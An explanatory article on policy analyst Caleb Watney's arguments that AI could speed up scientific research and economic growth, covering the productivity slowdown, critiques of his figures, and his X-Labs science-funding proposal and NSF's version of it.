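# Caleb Watney on whether AI will speed up science and economic growth

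## The productivity slowdown and Watney's early hopes for AI

Caleb Watney is an American policy analyst who works on how governments can speed up innovation. He argues that artificial intelligence could make scientific research much faster and so raise economic growth, but that the way the United States funds science would waste much of the gain. He took a master's degree in economics at George Mason University, worked at the Mercatus Center and the R Street Institute, and then became director of innovation policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. In 2021 he and Alec Stapp founded the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in the same city that works on innovation policy, and he was its co-CEO until 2026. According to IFP's page *Caleb Watney*, he oversaw its work on skilled immigration, emerging technology and metascience, the study of how societies organise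 and fund science. He is now Managing Director of Public Policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and sits on IFP's board.

### Total factor productivity and the Great Stagnation

Watney became interested in AI through an older puzzle, the slow growth of productivity in rich countries. Economists usually track the effect of better technology and methods with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The standard model writes output as Y = A × K^α × L^β, where K is capital, L is labour, the exponents set how much each contributes, and A is TFP. Statisticians can't observe A directly, so they subtract the combined growth of labour and capital from the growth of output and call the remainder TFP growth. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), for example, the output of private US businesses outside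 farming grew 2.6% in 2025 while their combined labour and capital grew 1.7%, which left TFP growth of 0.8% after rounding.

Because TFP is a remainder, it reflects more than technology. In *Answering the Techno-Pessimists (complete)*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith writes that an ageing workforce, burdensome regulation, slower gains in education and a shift of spending from goods to services can all lower TFP even when inventors are as productive as ever.

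The economist David Beckworth summarized US TFP growth when he interviewed Watney for the Macro Musings podcast episode *Caleb Watney on Cracks in the Great Stagnation*, using data from John Fernald of the San Francisco Federal Reserve. Beckworth said growth was just over 2% a year from the Second World War to the early 1970s, then about 0.5% until the early 1990s. It returned to nearly 2% around 2000, as information technology spread, but had been about 0.4% since 2005. The economist Tyler Cowen named this long slowdown the Great Stagnation in his 2011 book of that title.

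Some economists have suspected that the slowdown is a measurement error, since smartphones and free online services provide many benefits that economic statistics don't count. Beckworth cited Chad Syverson's 2017 finding that the missing growth is too large for these benefits to explain. Watney mostly agreed. He said that every era has had measurement biases, so anyone who doubts the slowdown would have to show that today's are worse than those of earlier decades. He added that much of what a smartphone provides is better leisure, which does not compound the way better production does.

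Small differences in the growth rate matter because they compound. Watney told Beckworth that living standards would be 30 to 40% higher if 2% growth had continued through the whole stagnation. This estimate can be checked against Beckworth's rates. The table shows the gap that opens when growth runs at 0.5% (in the first slowdown) or 0.4% (in the second) instead of 2%. The calculation is not Watney's, and the exact start and end years are assumptions.

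| Slow years counted | How much higher TFP would be at 2% |
|---|---|
| 1973–1993 | 34% |
| 1973–1995 | 39% |
| 2005–2020 | 27% |
| 1973–1993 and 2005–2020 | 70% |
| 1973–1995 and 2005–2020 | 76% |

So his figure matches only the first slowdown. Over the period he named, the loss is about twice as large, and the loss in living standards is probably larger still, because higher TFP also attracts investment. He was speaking off the cuff, and the error understates his own case. The arithmetic doesn't show whether any country could have sustained 2% growth for 75 years.

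### "Cracks in the Great Stagnation"

In October 2020 Cowen speculated that the stagnation might be ending. Watney took up the idea on 24 November in *Cracks in the Great Stagnation* (2020), an essay for the Progressive Policy Institute. He complained that in the preceding decades innovation had stayed in the digital world, while the physical environment looked much as it did in 1970. He then listed developments, most only weeks old, that suggested to him this was changing.

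The most important was the COVID-19 vaccine. Companies had developed it in under a year using mRNA, a new vaccine technology that Watney expected to be useful against other diseases. In transport, Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service in Arizona. In energy, the prices of solar power, wind power and batteries had fallen by 90%, 70% and 87% respectively over ten years, and there were promising reports on compact fusion reactors and deep geothermal wells. He also counted plant-based meat, Apple's M1 chip, a $299 virtual reality headset from Facebook, and a possible fiftyfold rise in network capacity over the next decade.

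AI was a small part of all this. It steered the driverless cars, and Nvidia had used the technique behind deepfakes to cut the bandwidth of video calls by a factor of ten. (Watney explained on Macro Musings that the sender transmits one image of a face and then only the movements of a few points on it, and the receiving computer animates the rest.) In the interview he added DALL-E, OpenAI's system for turning written descriptions into pictures. None of his examples involved scientific research. Smith, who responded to the essay in Noahpinion's *Techno-optimism for the 2020s*, thought AI might reverse the slowdown in drug discovery, and pointed to DeepMind's work on protein folding, which later became important to Watney too. Smith doubted that driverless cars, fusion or virtual reality would have much effect within the decade.

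Watney made his only quantitative claim about AI near the end of the essay, in a list of things that would have to go right. He wrote that specialised AI might find 20 to 40% improvements in basically every informationally complex task that people do. He gave no source for the range and did not say whether he meant speed, cost or quality.

The possible gain can be illustrated with some rough arithmetic, which is again not Watney's. Suppose that such tasks make up a quarter of all costs in the economy, and that "improvement" means a saving in cost. A 20% saving on those tasks would be worth about 5% of output, and a 40% saving about 10%. If businesses took ten years to adopt the tools, growth would be roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year higher during those years. Adding even the upper figure to Beckworth's 0.4% gives TFP growth of 1.4%, well short of the post-war rate. Once every firm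 had the tools, growth would fall back to its old pace, leaving the economy up to 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. A lasting one-point rise in the growth rate would also make the economy about 10% larger after ten years, but more than 60% larger after fifty.

Watney himself asked how far his examples were one-time payoffs from decades of past investment, and how far they were general-purpose technologies that would lead to further inventions. The mRNA vaccines could be either. He told Beckworth that they rested on publicly funded work such as the Human Genome Project, and that US spending on basic research had been falling as a share of GDP since about 1960, so future payoffs might be smaller. He also said that if virtual reality remained a gaming device, driverless cars always needed a human at the wheel and clean energy never became abundant, the stagnation would be more entrenched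 than he thought.

Watney also separated the rate of growth from its length, meaning how long a civilisation lasts, and argued that many of the new technologies would mainly help with the second. Clean energy at the same price as coal adds nothing to TFP, though it avoids damage from climate change. The vaccine might even lower measured labour productivity, as low-wage service workers went back to their jobs. These are fair points about what the statistics leave out, but they make the essay harder to test, because weak productivity figures would not by themselves refute it.

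### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

For AI to raise the growth rate permanently, it would have to improve the process that produces new ideas. In the best-known study of that process, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles I. Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb treat growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by research productivity. Research productivity is how much progress a given amount of research effort yields, so if the number of researchers doubles and growth stays the same, research productivity has halved. They found that it had fallen in many fields, including the effort to fit more transistors on a chip.

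On Noahpinion, Smith raises the obvious objection that although any single field gets harder as it ages, new fields keep opening. Before the 1940s, for example, there were no transistors to improve. He concedes that the paper's figures for the whole economy largely answer this, because total research effort has risen steeply and productivity growth has not accelerated. He explains that this is worrying in the long run because, in models Jones published in the 1990s, growth eventually depends on a growing population to supply the researchers, unless, Smith adds in passing, machines can do the research.

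Beckworth asked Watney whether the slowdown was therefore inevitable. Watney called the Bloom result very plausible, but thought it a mistake to assume it was a law of nature. It describes returns under the present system of universities, grants and journals, which he thought was badly flawed. Citation counts and the rules for promotion and tenure push researchers towards small, safe additions to existing work, and many published results fail to replicate. Hardly anyone has experimented with other ways of organising research, and he wanted to try those alternatives before "declaring defeat".

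Nearly everything Watney has proposed since builds on this answer, but in the interview it was a hypothesis without evidence. Harder problems and worse institutions would both mean more researchers for each advance, so the Bloom figures cannot show whether he is right. However, research productivity also fell in computer chips, where most of the work is done by companies, to which tenure and citation counts matter little. This suggests that institutions are not the whole explanation.

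### Slow deployment, and the objection from old trends

Watney was more careful about timing than the essay's title suggests. He expected driverless cars to spread city by city, like mobile phone coverage, as engineers tested them in each new place. On Macro Musings he explained that engineers solve the first 90% of the problems fairly quickly, but the last few per cent contain errors that nobody can predict. Companies also know that a single crash makes national news, so their cars must be far safer than human drivers before the public will trust them. Much of the cost of a taxi or a lorry is the driver's wage, so a vehicle that does most of the driving saves very little if someone still has to sit at the wheel. The last step is a bottleneck because it limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the other steps become.

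Other delays are political and legal. Watney doubted that America could still build the interstate highways or the Hoover Dam, and he blamed the number of people and bodies that can block a project. For example, he said wealthy landowners near New York were holding up an offshore wind farm because its cable would require a few months of construction under their town. He guessed, without citing a study, that a hyperloop, a proposed high-speed transport system, would spend three to five years in litigation under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews.

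The sharpest criticism of the essay came from a blogger at Applied Divinity Studies, whom Noahpinion quotes at length. The blogger pointed out that the price of solar power had dropped from $1.68 to $0.88 a watt around 2012, and from $0.55 to $0.46 around 2017, in years when the stagnation thesis still looked convincing. The blogger asked why Watney considered further drops a "crack" in 2020 when prices had been falling for ten years.

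Smith replied that a technology affects the economy only when people have built a lot of it. In 2019 solar supplied about 3% of the world's electricity, which was too little to move any national statistic, though 30% certainly would. Price matters too, because a solar plant that produces power at 97% of the cost of coal does almost nothing for productivity, while one at a half or a third of the cost does a great deal. Beckworth had raised a similar argument in the interview, citing work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson on how general-purpose technologies can take decades to raise productivity. Smith's is a good answer for solar and batteries, but it weakens Watney's case on timing. If ten years of steep price falls had no visible effect on productivity, then impressive announcements in the autumn of 2020 are weak evidence about growth in the next few years, and so is impressive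 AI.

Watney came close to admitting that his optimism was more than a forecast. He told Beckworth that optimism is partly self-fulfilling, since people who think technology has little more to offer will not push for the changes it needs.

### US productivity since the essay

TFP grew 3.9% in 2021, as the economy reopened, according to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. It fell 1.1% in 2022, then grew 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8% in the next three years. Excluding the 2021 rebound, compound growth from 2022 to 2025 was about 0.7% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics prefers to compare whole business cycles, and by that method TFP grew 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6% from 2007 to 2019 but still only about half the post-war rate. These figures are only loosely comparable with Beckworth's, because he used a different series.

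Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, looks better. It rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker, even if TFP doesn't grow. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised labour productivity growth over the current business cycle up from 2.0 to 2.2% a year. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the latest quarterly growth as an annual rate of 3.6%, with manufacturing at only 0.3%. Quarterly figures are volatile, and the rise over the year to that quarter was a more ordinary 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

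None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, and they are a poor guide to whether growth will speed up or slow down over the next decade. Smith cites the economists Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills, who found that forecasts based on recent TFP trends would have missed the slowdown of the 1970s, the recovery of the 1990s and the slowdown that followed.

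## Why Watney thinks AI could speed up research and what would hold it back

Scientific research was missing from Watney's examples in 2020, but by 2025 it had become the centre of his case for AI. He made the argument most fully in *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, an essay IFP published in August 2025. He argues that science drives economic growth and that AI can multiply what scientists produce. But AI for science, meaning the use of AI models to predict, design, analyse or run experiments, needs large teams that stay together for years, while most federal grants support individual scientists on short projects. He thinks the country will miss many of the breakthroughs AI makes possible unless the government also funds research in other ways.

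### How much growth comes from science

Watney starts by writing that scientific innovation accounts for about 50% of annual GDP growth and 25% of productivity growth since the Second World War, and that an additional dollar of public research spending returns roughly $2 to $5 in GDP. For these three figures he links, in order, to a 2021 paper by the economist Benjamin Jones, the Royal Society's *Science and the economy* (2024), and a newsletter by Matt Clancy, a former IFP colleague.

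Watney applies both percentages to scientific innovation in general, but they can't both describe it. GDP grows partly because more people work, which has little to do with science, so science should account for a larger share of productivity growth than of GDP growth. Watney's figures are the reverse. The 25% would make sense if it covered only government-funded research.

The 50% estimate is also somewhat high. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data for 2025, TFP growth made up about 31% of output growth. Better technology also attracts investment, and including the growth from that investment raises the share to about 46%, if capital earns a third of all income. (Watney doesn't make this calculation, and a single year is only a rough guide.) The share gets close to half only if science is credited with all TFP growth, including the part that has other causes.

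The Royal Society's report is more cautious than Watney's use of it suggests. Its executive summary doesn't attribute a specific share of productivity growth to science. The Royal Society argues there that studies of the return on research capture "only a small slice" of the value, because the benefits can take decades to arrive and spread to people who never paid for the work. In the introduction, it calls the mechanisms by which science turns into growth obscure. The report supports Watney's general point that science matters a great deal, but not a precise percentage.

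The $2 to $5 estimate is the most useful of the three figures, since a government deciding on a budget needs to know what an extra dollar would return. But Clancy asks in a heading for "a reasonable guess" at that return, and Watney presents the answer as a finding. The estimate also covers money spent through the present funding system, so it doesn't measure what AI or new institutions would add. Watney's argument depends only on the weaker claim that science is a large source of growth, which few economists would dispute.

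### What AlphaFold 2, GNoME and Evo 2 do

Watney bases his claim that AI can multiply scientific output on three models. One is AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, which predicts the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. AlphaFold 2 predicts this structure from the sequence of amino acids in minutes, while Watney says experiments take months or years. Its developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

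GNoME, another Google DeepMind model, predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals. Watney writes that it proposed 2.2 million structures "in just 17 days", and that about 380,000 of them appear to be stable. The 17-day figure probably comes from a companion experiment, in which a robotic laboratory at Berkeley ran for 17 days to make new materials.

The third model, Evo 2, comes from the Arc Institute, a research institute in California funded by philanthropy. Its developers trained it on more than 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, much as OpenAI trained ChatGPT on text. Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is harmful. Watney reports that it is over 90% accurate for BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of mutations in the test. If 80% of them were harmless, a program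 that called every mutation harmless would be 80% accurate. Watney writes in a newspaper article that Evo 2 can also help design gene-editing systems, which might one day treat disorders such as cystic fibrosis.

In each case, a fast prediction replaces or narrows down a slow search, but this speeds up only one step of the research. Somebody still has to make the crystal and find a use for it, or turn a protein's structure into a drug. Watney doesn't estimate how much faster a whole field moves once it has such a tool, so going from these three models to a multiplied scientific output is an extrapolation.

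The models also needed data that somebody else had collected. *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), a submission to the White House that IFP lists among Watney's publications, notes that AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, and credits a government programme, the Protein Structure Initiative, with making it possible. Researchers looking for new antibiotics among short proteins called peptides have only a few thousand tested sequences, in scattered and badly maintained databases. IFP proposes spending $350 million over five years to test a million peptides. It says one automated machine can make and test 8,000 every two weeks. At that rate, a single machine would take a little under five years to test them all. IFP thinks a shortage of data is the main constraint in this field, and that ordinary equipment could produce the data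 if someone paid for it.

### Why standard grants suit AI research badly

In *NSF Tech Labs* (2025), an op-ed for the Wall Street Journal, Watney traces the American system to Vannevar Bush, the engineer whose 1945 essay "Science: The Endless Frontier" called for government money to support university scientists pursuing their own ideas. He says small grants to individuals worked brilliantly for decades, when a few graduate students and modest equipment were enough for world-class work. Since then, much of the most important research has come to need big datasets and teams. His examples include the discovery of the Higgs boson, which took thousands of physicists and a multibillion-dollar accelerator, and the wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain.

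Funding has changed less. Watney writes that about two-thirds of research money at the National Science Foundation (NSF) goes to individual university investigators in small awards, and that the share at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is often above 80%. His example of the Higgs boson doesn't fit his complaint well, though, because governments paid for that accelerator, so they can already support enormous teams when a field agrees on one machine. The complaint applies better to work that is too large for a professor's laboratory but too small or uncertain for an international treaty.

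Watney explains the misfit through the R01, the standard NIH research grant. It gives a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, three to five years of funding for a project he or she has specified in advance. The version of the essay on the Institute for Progress website puts the budget at about $600,000 a year, while the original PDF puts it at $600,000 in total. The yearly figure is more plausible, because a total of $600,000 would leave a laboratory with $120,000 to $200,000 a year, less than the $246,000 he gives for the average NSF grant.

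Even at $600,000 a year, an R01 grant totals $1.8 million to $3 million over its life. Watney argues that this is far too little to train a foundation model, a large model that other researchers can adapt to many tasks, or to build the dataset behind it. The independent laboratories he wants the government to fund would each get $10 million to $50 million a year, roughly 17 to 83 times the grant's yearly amount.

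Besides money, a project like Evo 2 needs machine-learning researchers, biologists, software engineers and people to manage data, and a single university laboratory rarely has them all. Graduate students and postdocs do much of the daily work in such a laboratory, but they are there to train, and they take their knowledge with them when they leave. Watney would prefer permanent staff scientists and engineers, as in industry. Researchers must also specify their projects in advance, though teams working on AI often can't tell at the start which direction will succeed.

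Reviewers make this worse, in his view, because they prefer safe proposals that resemble earlier work. He develops the point in *American Science Should Take a Lot More Risks*, which appeared in the New York Times in March 2025 and on IFP's website that August. It begins with Katalin Karikó, a biochemist who believed in the early 1990s that messenger RNA could make cells produce their own medicines. NIH reviewers repeatedly rejected her applications, and her employer demoted her. Her work later led to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 and a Nobel Prize, after a delay Watney puts at a decade. The story shows that reviewers can make a serious mistake, but not how often they do, because people rarely write about rejected ideas that would have failed.

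The same article discusses the Trump administration's cuts to science, including an NIH plan to limit what it pays universities for indirect costs, such as buildings, utilities and administrators, to 15% of a grant. Watney estimated that this would take $4 billion a year out of biomedical research and feared that universities would close laboratories. He agreed that paying indirect costs without a limit encourages waste. But computing clusters and specialised engineers are also hard to assign to a single project's budget, so he expected AI research to need more spending on some indirect costs and less on others.

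### Paperwork as a bottleneck

Watney writes in the X-Labs essay that the best investigators "spend nearly half of their time on grant writing". This overstates his source, a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce paperwork. The survey's previous edition, described in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014), covered federal regulations and requirements in general, including progress reports, ethics reviews and purchasing rules as well as applications. It surveyed investigators on federal projects, not only the best ones. Watney is more careful in the New York Times, where he refers to paperwork and other administrative tasks, and in the Wall Street Journal, where he refers to compliance and grant management.

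A simple calculation, not Watney's own, shows why the figure matters for AI. Suppose an investigator spends half their time on paperwork and half on research, and AI makes only the research ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 55, with 50 for paperwork and 5 for research, so it gets done about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast research would only double the speed. The gain would be much larger if AI helped with the paperwork too.

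| Speed of paperwork | Overall speed-up when research is ten times faster |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.8 times |
| Twice as fast | 3.3 times |
| Five times as fast | 6.7 times |
| Ten times as fast | 10 times |

The table also supports Watney's belief that reform and AI complement each other. Without AI, halving the paperwork would make the whole process only 1.3 times as fast. Once research is ten times faster, the same reform raises the overall speed-up from 1.8 times to 3.3 times.

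The calculation assumes that paperwork grows in proportion to research. If paperwork took the same time each year regardless of how much research the laboratory did, research in the other half of the year could still grow tenfold. Real grants fall between these two cases, because a laboratory can do extra studies under one R01 but has to apply again for a new project. Students and postdocs also keep working while the principal investigator writes. A factor of 1.8 is therefore too pessimistic for many laboratories.

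AI would save scientists time on reports and compliance forms, provided the agencies didn't respond by asking for more of them. It can already draft grant applications too, but that might not save time overall, because scientists compete for a fixed pot of money. Suppose an agency funds 1,000 of 5,000 applications. If AI halves the work of writing one and scientists respond by sending 10,000, the success rate drops from 20% to 10%, and winning a grant takes as much work on average as before. Reviewers also have twice as many applications to read.

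Writing grant applications faster also doesn't shorten the wait for a decision. Watney says that researchers can wait up to 20 months for their money. With a wait that long, a four-year project takes 68 months in all. If AI cut the project itself to a tenth of its length, the total would still be about 25 months, including the 20-month wait.

### Whether anyone else will fill the gap

Watney doubts that companies or other agencies will make up for how badly federal grants suit AI research. Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, the corporate laboratories behind the transistor and much of personal computing, once did long-term research, but he thinks industry now concentrates on products it can sell soon. Many uses of AI in science are years away from a market or create public goods, which benefit people who don't pay for them. The Institute for Progress's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* gives as examples research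 into treatments that nobody can patent and an AI that checks whether published studies replicate.

Two of Watney's three main examples nevertheless came from Google. He replies that such companies have taken on particular scientific problems but ultimately answer to shareholders. This is a reasonable prediction about which problems companies will neglect, but it doesn't show that they will neglect most of the valuable ones. The same reasoning would have made AlphaFold 2 seem an unlikely project for Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

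He rules out the rest more briefly. The defence research agency DARPA and its health counterpart ARPA-H fund projects rather than lasting institutions. The national laboratories have powerful equipment, but they are bureaucratic and cover a limited range of subjects. NIH and NSF offer grants for larger centres, but he says these often end up as bundles of separate projects by individual professors. Universities slow things down even after a discovery, because the offices that license their inventions tend to demand high fees and shares in new companies. Foundations have paid for much of the work he admires, including the Arc Institute, but in the Wall Street Journal he points out that the federal government spends close to $200 billion a year on research and development, far more than any foundation could.

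Watney cites no evaluation for most of these judgements, and his own table of historical models contains some exceptions. It includes the Broad Institute, a genomics centre partly funded by NIH, and DARPA itself, whose results include the early internet and GPS. He also mentions a large census of brain cells that NIH paid for with a patchwork of grants. He fairly treats the patchwork as a sign of how badly the system fits such work, but the scientists did get their money. The evidence suggests that American agencies can fund this kind of work, though with difficulty and less often than he would like.

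### Laboratory work, clinical trials and the pace of AI

Better funding wouldn't remove every delay. A model can generate a candidate material in seconds, but a chemist still has to make it, and a drug still has to go through trials in patients. Watney says little about these delays in his own articles. The fullest discussion is in *Catalyzing a Golden Age*, where IFP previews proposals by outside experts. Charles Yang wanted automated "self-driving" laboratories to close the gap between designing a material on a computer and testing it. Another proposal combined AI-generated hypotheses with hundreds of fast clinical trials, with the goal of eliminating 99% of humanity's disease burden. IFP gave no evidence in the preview that this was achievable, and Watney's only connection to the proposal is that his institute planned to publish it.

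In the submission, IFP also discusses risks that are mostly absent from Watney's essays on science funding. It warns that the benefits of AI may not arrive by default, because companies will build whatever is easiest and most profitable first. The same systems that speed up medicine could help someone make a biological weapon, and coding agents that raise productivity could also look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. IFP therefore wants the government to speed up protective uses so that they arrive before harmful ones, for instance by using AI to discover vaccines before it can help engineer pathogens.

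IFP's only comment in the submission on how fast AI itself will improve is that securing data centres will be critical if many AI researchers are right that AI will automate AI research and become the main driver of its own progress. When Watney changed jobs in July 2026, he said in Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) that AI "may be the most consequential technology transition in modern history", and that handling it would take capable institutions, many of which don't exist yet. He gave no date or growth rate. None of his writings from 2025 and 2026 covered here forecasts AI's effect on economic growth. The closest he has come is a range of 20 to 40%, which he gave in 2020 without explaining it.

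## The science policy Watney proposes

### Public money for the AI research that companies neglect

Watney wants the government to pay for useful research that companies neglect. He set out this view for AI in October 2023, when he testified to two subcommittees of the House science committee. In his written testimony, *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, he argues that the government should fund AI research even though companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, because the direction of research matters as well as the amount. A company earns more from a new product than from understanding how its model makes decisions, and it prefers to publish results from tests on which its model does well.

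Watney asked for money in four areas. One was interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. He thought hospitals, banks and courts couldn't trust AI without it, and suggested an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. Another was defensive cybersecurity. The head of Anthropic had admitted that a determined foreign government could steal the company's model weights, the numbers that make a model work. Watney hoped new techniques could keep the weights encrypted even while a model runs, so a thief would need access to the machines themselves. But the techniques were immature and made computing much less efficient.

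He also wanted better ways to evaluate AI models, because many tests in 2023 were multiple-choice exams that new models quickly mastered. He preferred public rankings like the one the National Institute of Standards and Technology runs for face recognition. He also wanted research on privacy techniques such as federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while each keeps its own data.

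Watney ended by claiming that "governance is downstream of technological feasibility", meaning that a government can only require what engineers know how to do. Suppose a regulator wants banks to explain why an AI system refused someone a loan (the example is not Watney's). If nobody can explain the system's decisions, the regulator has to ban it or do without explanations. Better interpretability would make that choice less severe, though Watney conceded that research won't remove such trade-offs entirely. His claim seems right but incomplete, because a rule or a public ranking can also push companies to develop technology they lack, as in his own example of the face recognition tests.

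In the same testimony, he pressed the committee on Other Transaction Authority (OTA), which lets agencies make funding agreements outside the usual rules for grants and contracts. Congress had given NSF this authority in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Watney thought agencies would hesitate to use it creatively unless Congress pushed them. Two years later, he made it the legal basis of his main proposal.

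### The X-Labs proposal

In his August 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, Watney proposed that the government fund 25 X-Labs for seven years, at $10 million to $50 million a year each. An X-Lab would be an independent research organisation with a block grant, which it could spend at its own discretion. Watney wanted X-Labs to do work that ordinary grants suit badly, and he divided the awards into four types.

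X01 ("Excellence") would fund basic science institutes modeled on the Arc Institute or the Janelia Research Campus. Each would assemble the best team it could and let the team choose its problems.

X02 ("Execution") would pay for a specific dataset, instrument or platform that science lacks. Professors get little credit for building such things, and companies can't make enough money from them. X02 is modeled on the focused research organization (FRO), a time-limited non-profit team run like a start-up. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed FROs in 2020, as Correa (2026) recounts in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. The non-profit Convergent Research has since launched ten with philanthropic money. Correa credits FROs with the largest map yet of how drugs interact with their targets, and with a 27-fold cut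 in the cost of studying proteins in bulk. IFP's plan to test a million peptides is the kind of project X02 would suit, but at $350 million over five years, or $70 million a year, it would exceed even the largest award unless the work were spread over seven years.

X03 ("Experimentation") would go to organisations that make grants themselves. Their staff would look for people or ideas to back before most experts agreed on them, much as angel investors back young companies. Watney would judge these labs on all their grants together, since most individual grants might fail. Some labs would also run metascience experiments on how best to choose research.

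X04 ("Exploration") would give new teams $1 million to $3 million over two years to plan an institution and test the concept. Without these grants, the larger awards would tend to go to organisations that already exist.

A small group of expert reviewers would choose the labs. Watney wants them to make "taste-based" judgements of a proposal's novelty, feasibility and likely impact, and to give less weight to an applicant's past success in winning grants. His reason, given in an earlier version of the proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, is that nobody can predict which project will succeed, but it may be easier to recognise an organisation with good leaders and a strong record, as investors do when they judge venture capital firms. This approach works better for renewing a lab than for choosing a new one, which has no record as an organisation.

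The earlier version has the same four types, award sizes and seven-year term, but it calls for 20 labs by 2026 and says that the money should come from reallocated NSF, NIH and Department of Energy (DOE) budgets. Watney dropped the word "reallocated" in August. The earlier version is about team science in general, in fields such as biotechnology, materials and energy, and AI appears mainly in the example of Evo 2. In August he made AI the main reason for the labs, although he hardly changed the design. X-Labs could therefore be worthwhile even if AI did little for science.

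### What X-Labs would cost, and the cap on renewals

Watney puts the cost at about 1% of the combined science budgets of the NSF, NIH and DOE, and he gives the same share for 20 labs as for 25. The table shows our own calculation to check this, which assumes that the three budgets total about $65 billion a year.

| Average award per year | 20 labs | 25 labs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $200 million (0.3%) | $250 million (0.4%) |
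| $30 million | $600 million (0.9%) | $750 million (1.2%) |
| $50 million | $1 billion (1.5%) | $1.25 billion (1.9%) |

So 1% is a fair estimate if the average award is near the middle of the range. X04 grants would add a little more. If the labs did well, Watney wanted Congress to make the programme five to ten times larger, which would bring it to between 5 and 10% of the three budgets.

To make room for new labs, Watney would let no more than 70% of the labs renew for a second term. At most 17 of the 25 could continue, and at least eight would lose their grant after seven years, however well they had done. The cap might do little harm, because X02 teams should finish their work and disband anyway, and if eight did so, all the other labs could renew. But if most of the labs were X01 institutes, the agencies would have to drop some good ones. Scientists expecting this might start looking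 for other jobs in the fifth or sixth year, which would undermine the stability the long grant is supposed to provide. Watney doesn't say how many labs of each type he wants.

### Grant lotteries and foreign scientists

Watney also wants agencies to test how they choose ordinary grants. He told Congress in 2023 that IFP had just signed a research partnership with NSF to improve the agency's grantmaking. IFP would design and run experiments for NSF under the agreement, according to *The Institute for Progress and Science* (Woods, 2026). A grant lottery is well suited to such a test. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, and the agency draws the winners at random from the rest. This gives an unusual idea the same chance as a safe one, and because the draw is random, any later difference between winners and losers shows what the money achieved. Lotteries and X-Labs both aim to stop cautious panels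 from screening out the best ideas. But Watney's plan for X-Labs relies on a few experts with excellent judgement, while a lottery makes sense if experts can't reliably rank the good proposals, so there is reason to try both.

IFP's work on skilled immigration, which Watney oversaw, serves the same goal. In the terms Bloom and his colleagues use, better funding raises research productivity, and recruiting foreign scientists raises the number of researchers in the United States. These gains multiply, so 10% more researchers who are each 10% more productive make 21% more progress. The world gains less than America does, because many of these scientists would otherwise have done research at home, though some would have had worse equipment and fewer colleagues. American policy has been less welcoming on immigration. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can work in the laboratories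 NSF is now setting up but can't hold senior positions there, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*.

### What the government has adopted

On 12 December 2025 NSF (2025) announced Tech Labs, a programme for independent teams working on problems that universities and companies can't easily solve alone. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed the same day, Watney put the budget at up to $1 billion over five years. In May 2026 NSF relaunched the programme as X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years, which lowered the maximum average budget from $200 million a year to $150 million.

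The first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems. In September NSF added AI for physical systems and two topics for later in the year, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". In early December 2026 NSF's programme page still listed no awards, and the introductory webinar for the last topic was due in January 2027.

The details differ from Watney's plan in several ways. The NSF figures in the table come from the agency's announcements, Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'*, and *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, a news report for Science by Mervis (2026). The yearly averages are calculations.

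| | Watney's proposal (August 2025) | NSF X-Labs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Probably NSF, NIH and DOE | NSF |
| Number of labs | 25 | Perhaps six |
| Cost per year | $250 million to $1.25 billion | $150 million on average |
| Size of award | $10–50 million a year | $1.5 million for a nine-month trial, then $10–50 million a year |
| Length | Seven years, with a 70% cap on renewals | Up to about six years |
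| Payment | Block grant | Payments tied to milestones |
| Research | Basic science, tools and regranting | Platform technologies in topics NSF chooses |

NSF has adopted something close to X02. It wants teams to develop technologies until private investors will take over, and it has no equivalent of the open-ended X01 institutes. Watney noticed this early, and said in *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025) that he would love to see the model used for "more blue sky, basic research".

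Watney's contribution is fairly clear, though NSF credits "emerging and established think tanks" without naming him. The name, the $10 million to $50 million range and the use of OTA all match his proposal, and Correa, who supports the programme, writes that Watney's "sharp policy thinking" nudged it along. But other people had developed the underlying ideas. Correa had championed FROs since 2020, and IFP published Ben Reinhardt's *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* in 2022. In *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz 2026), Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs at NSF, says he had followed the discussion since the early days of FROs.

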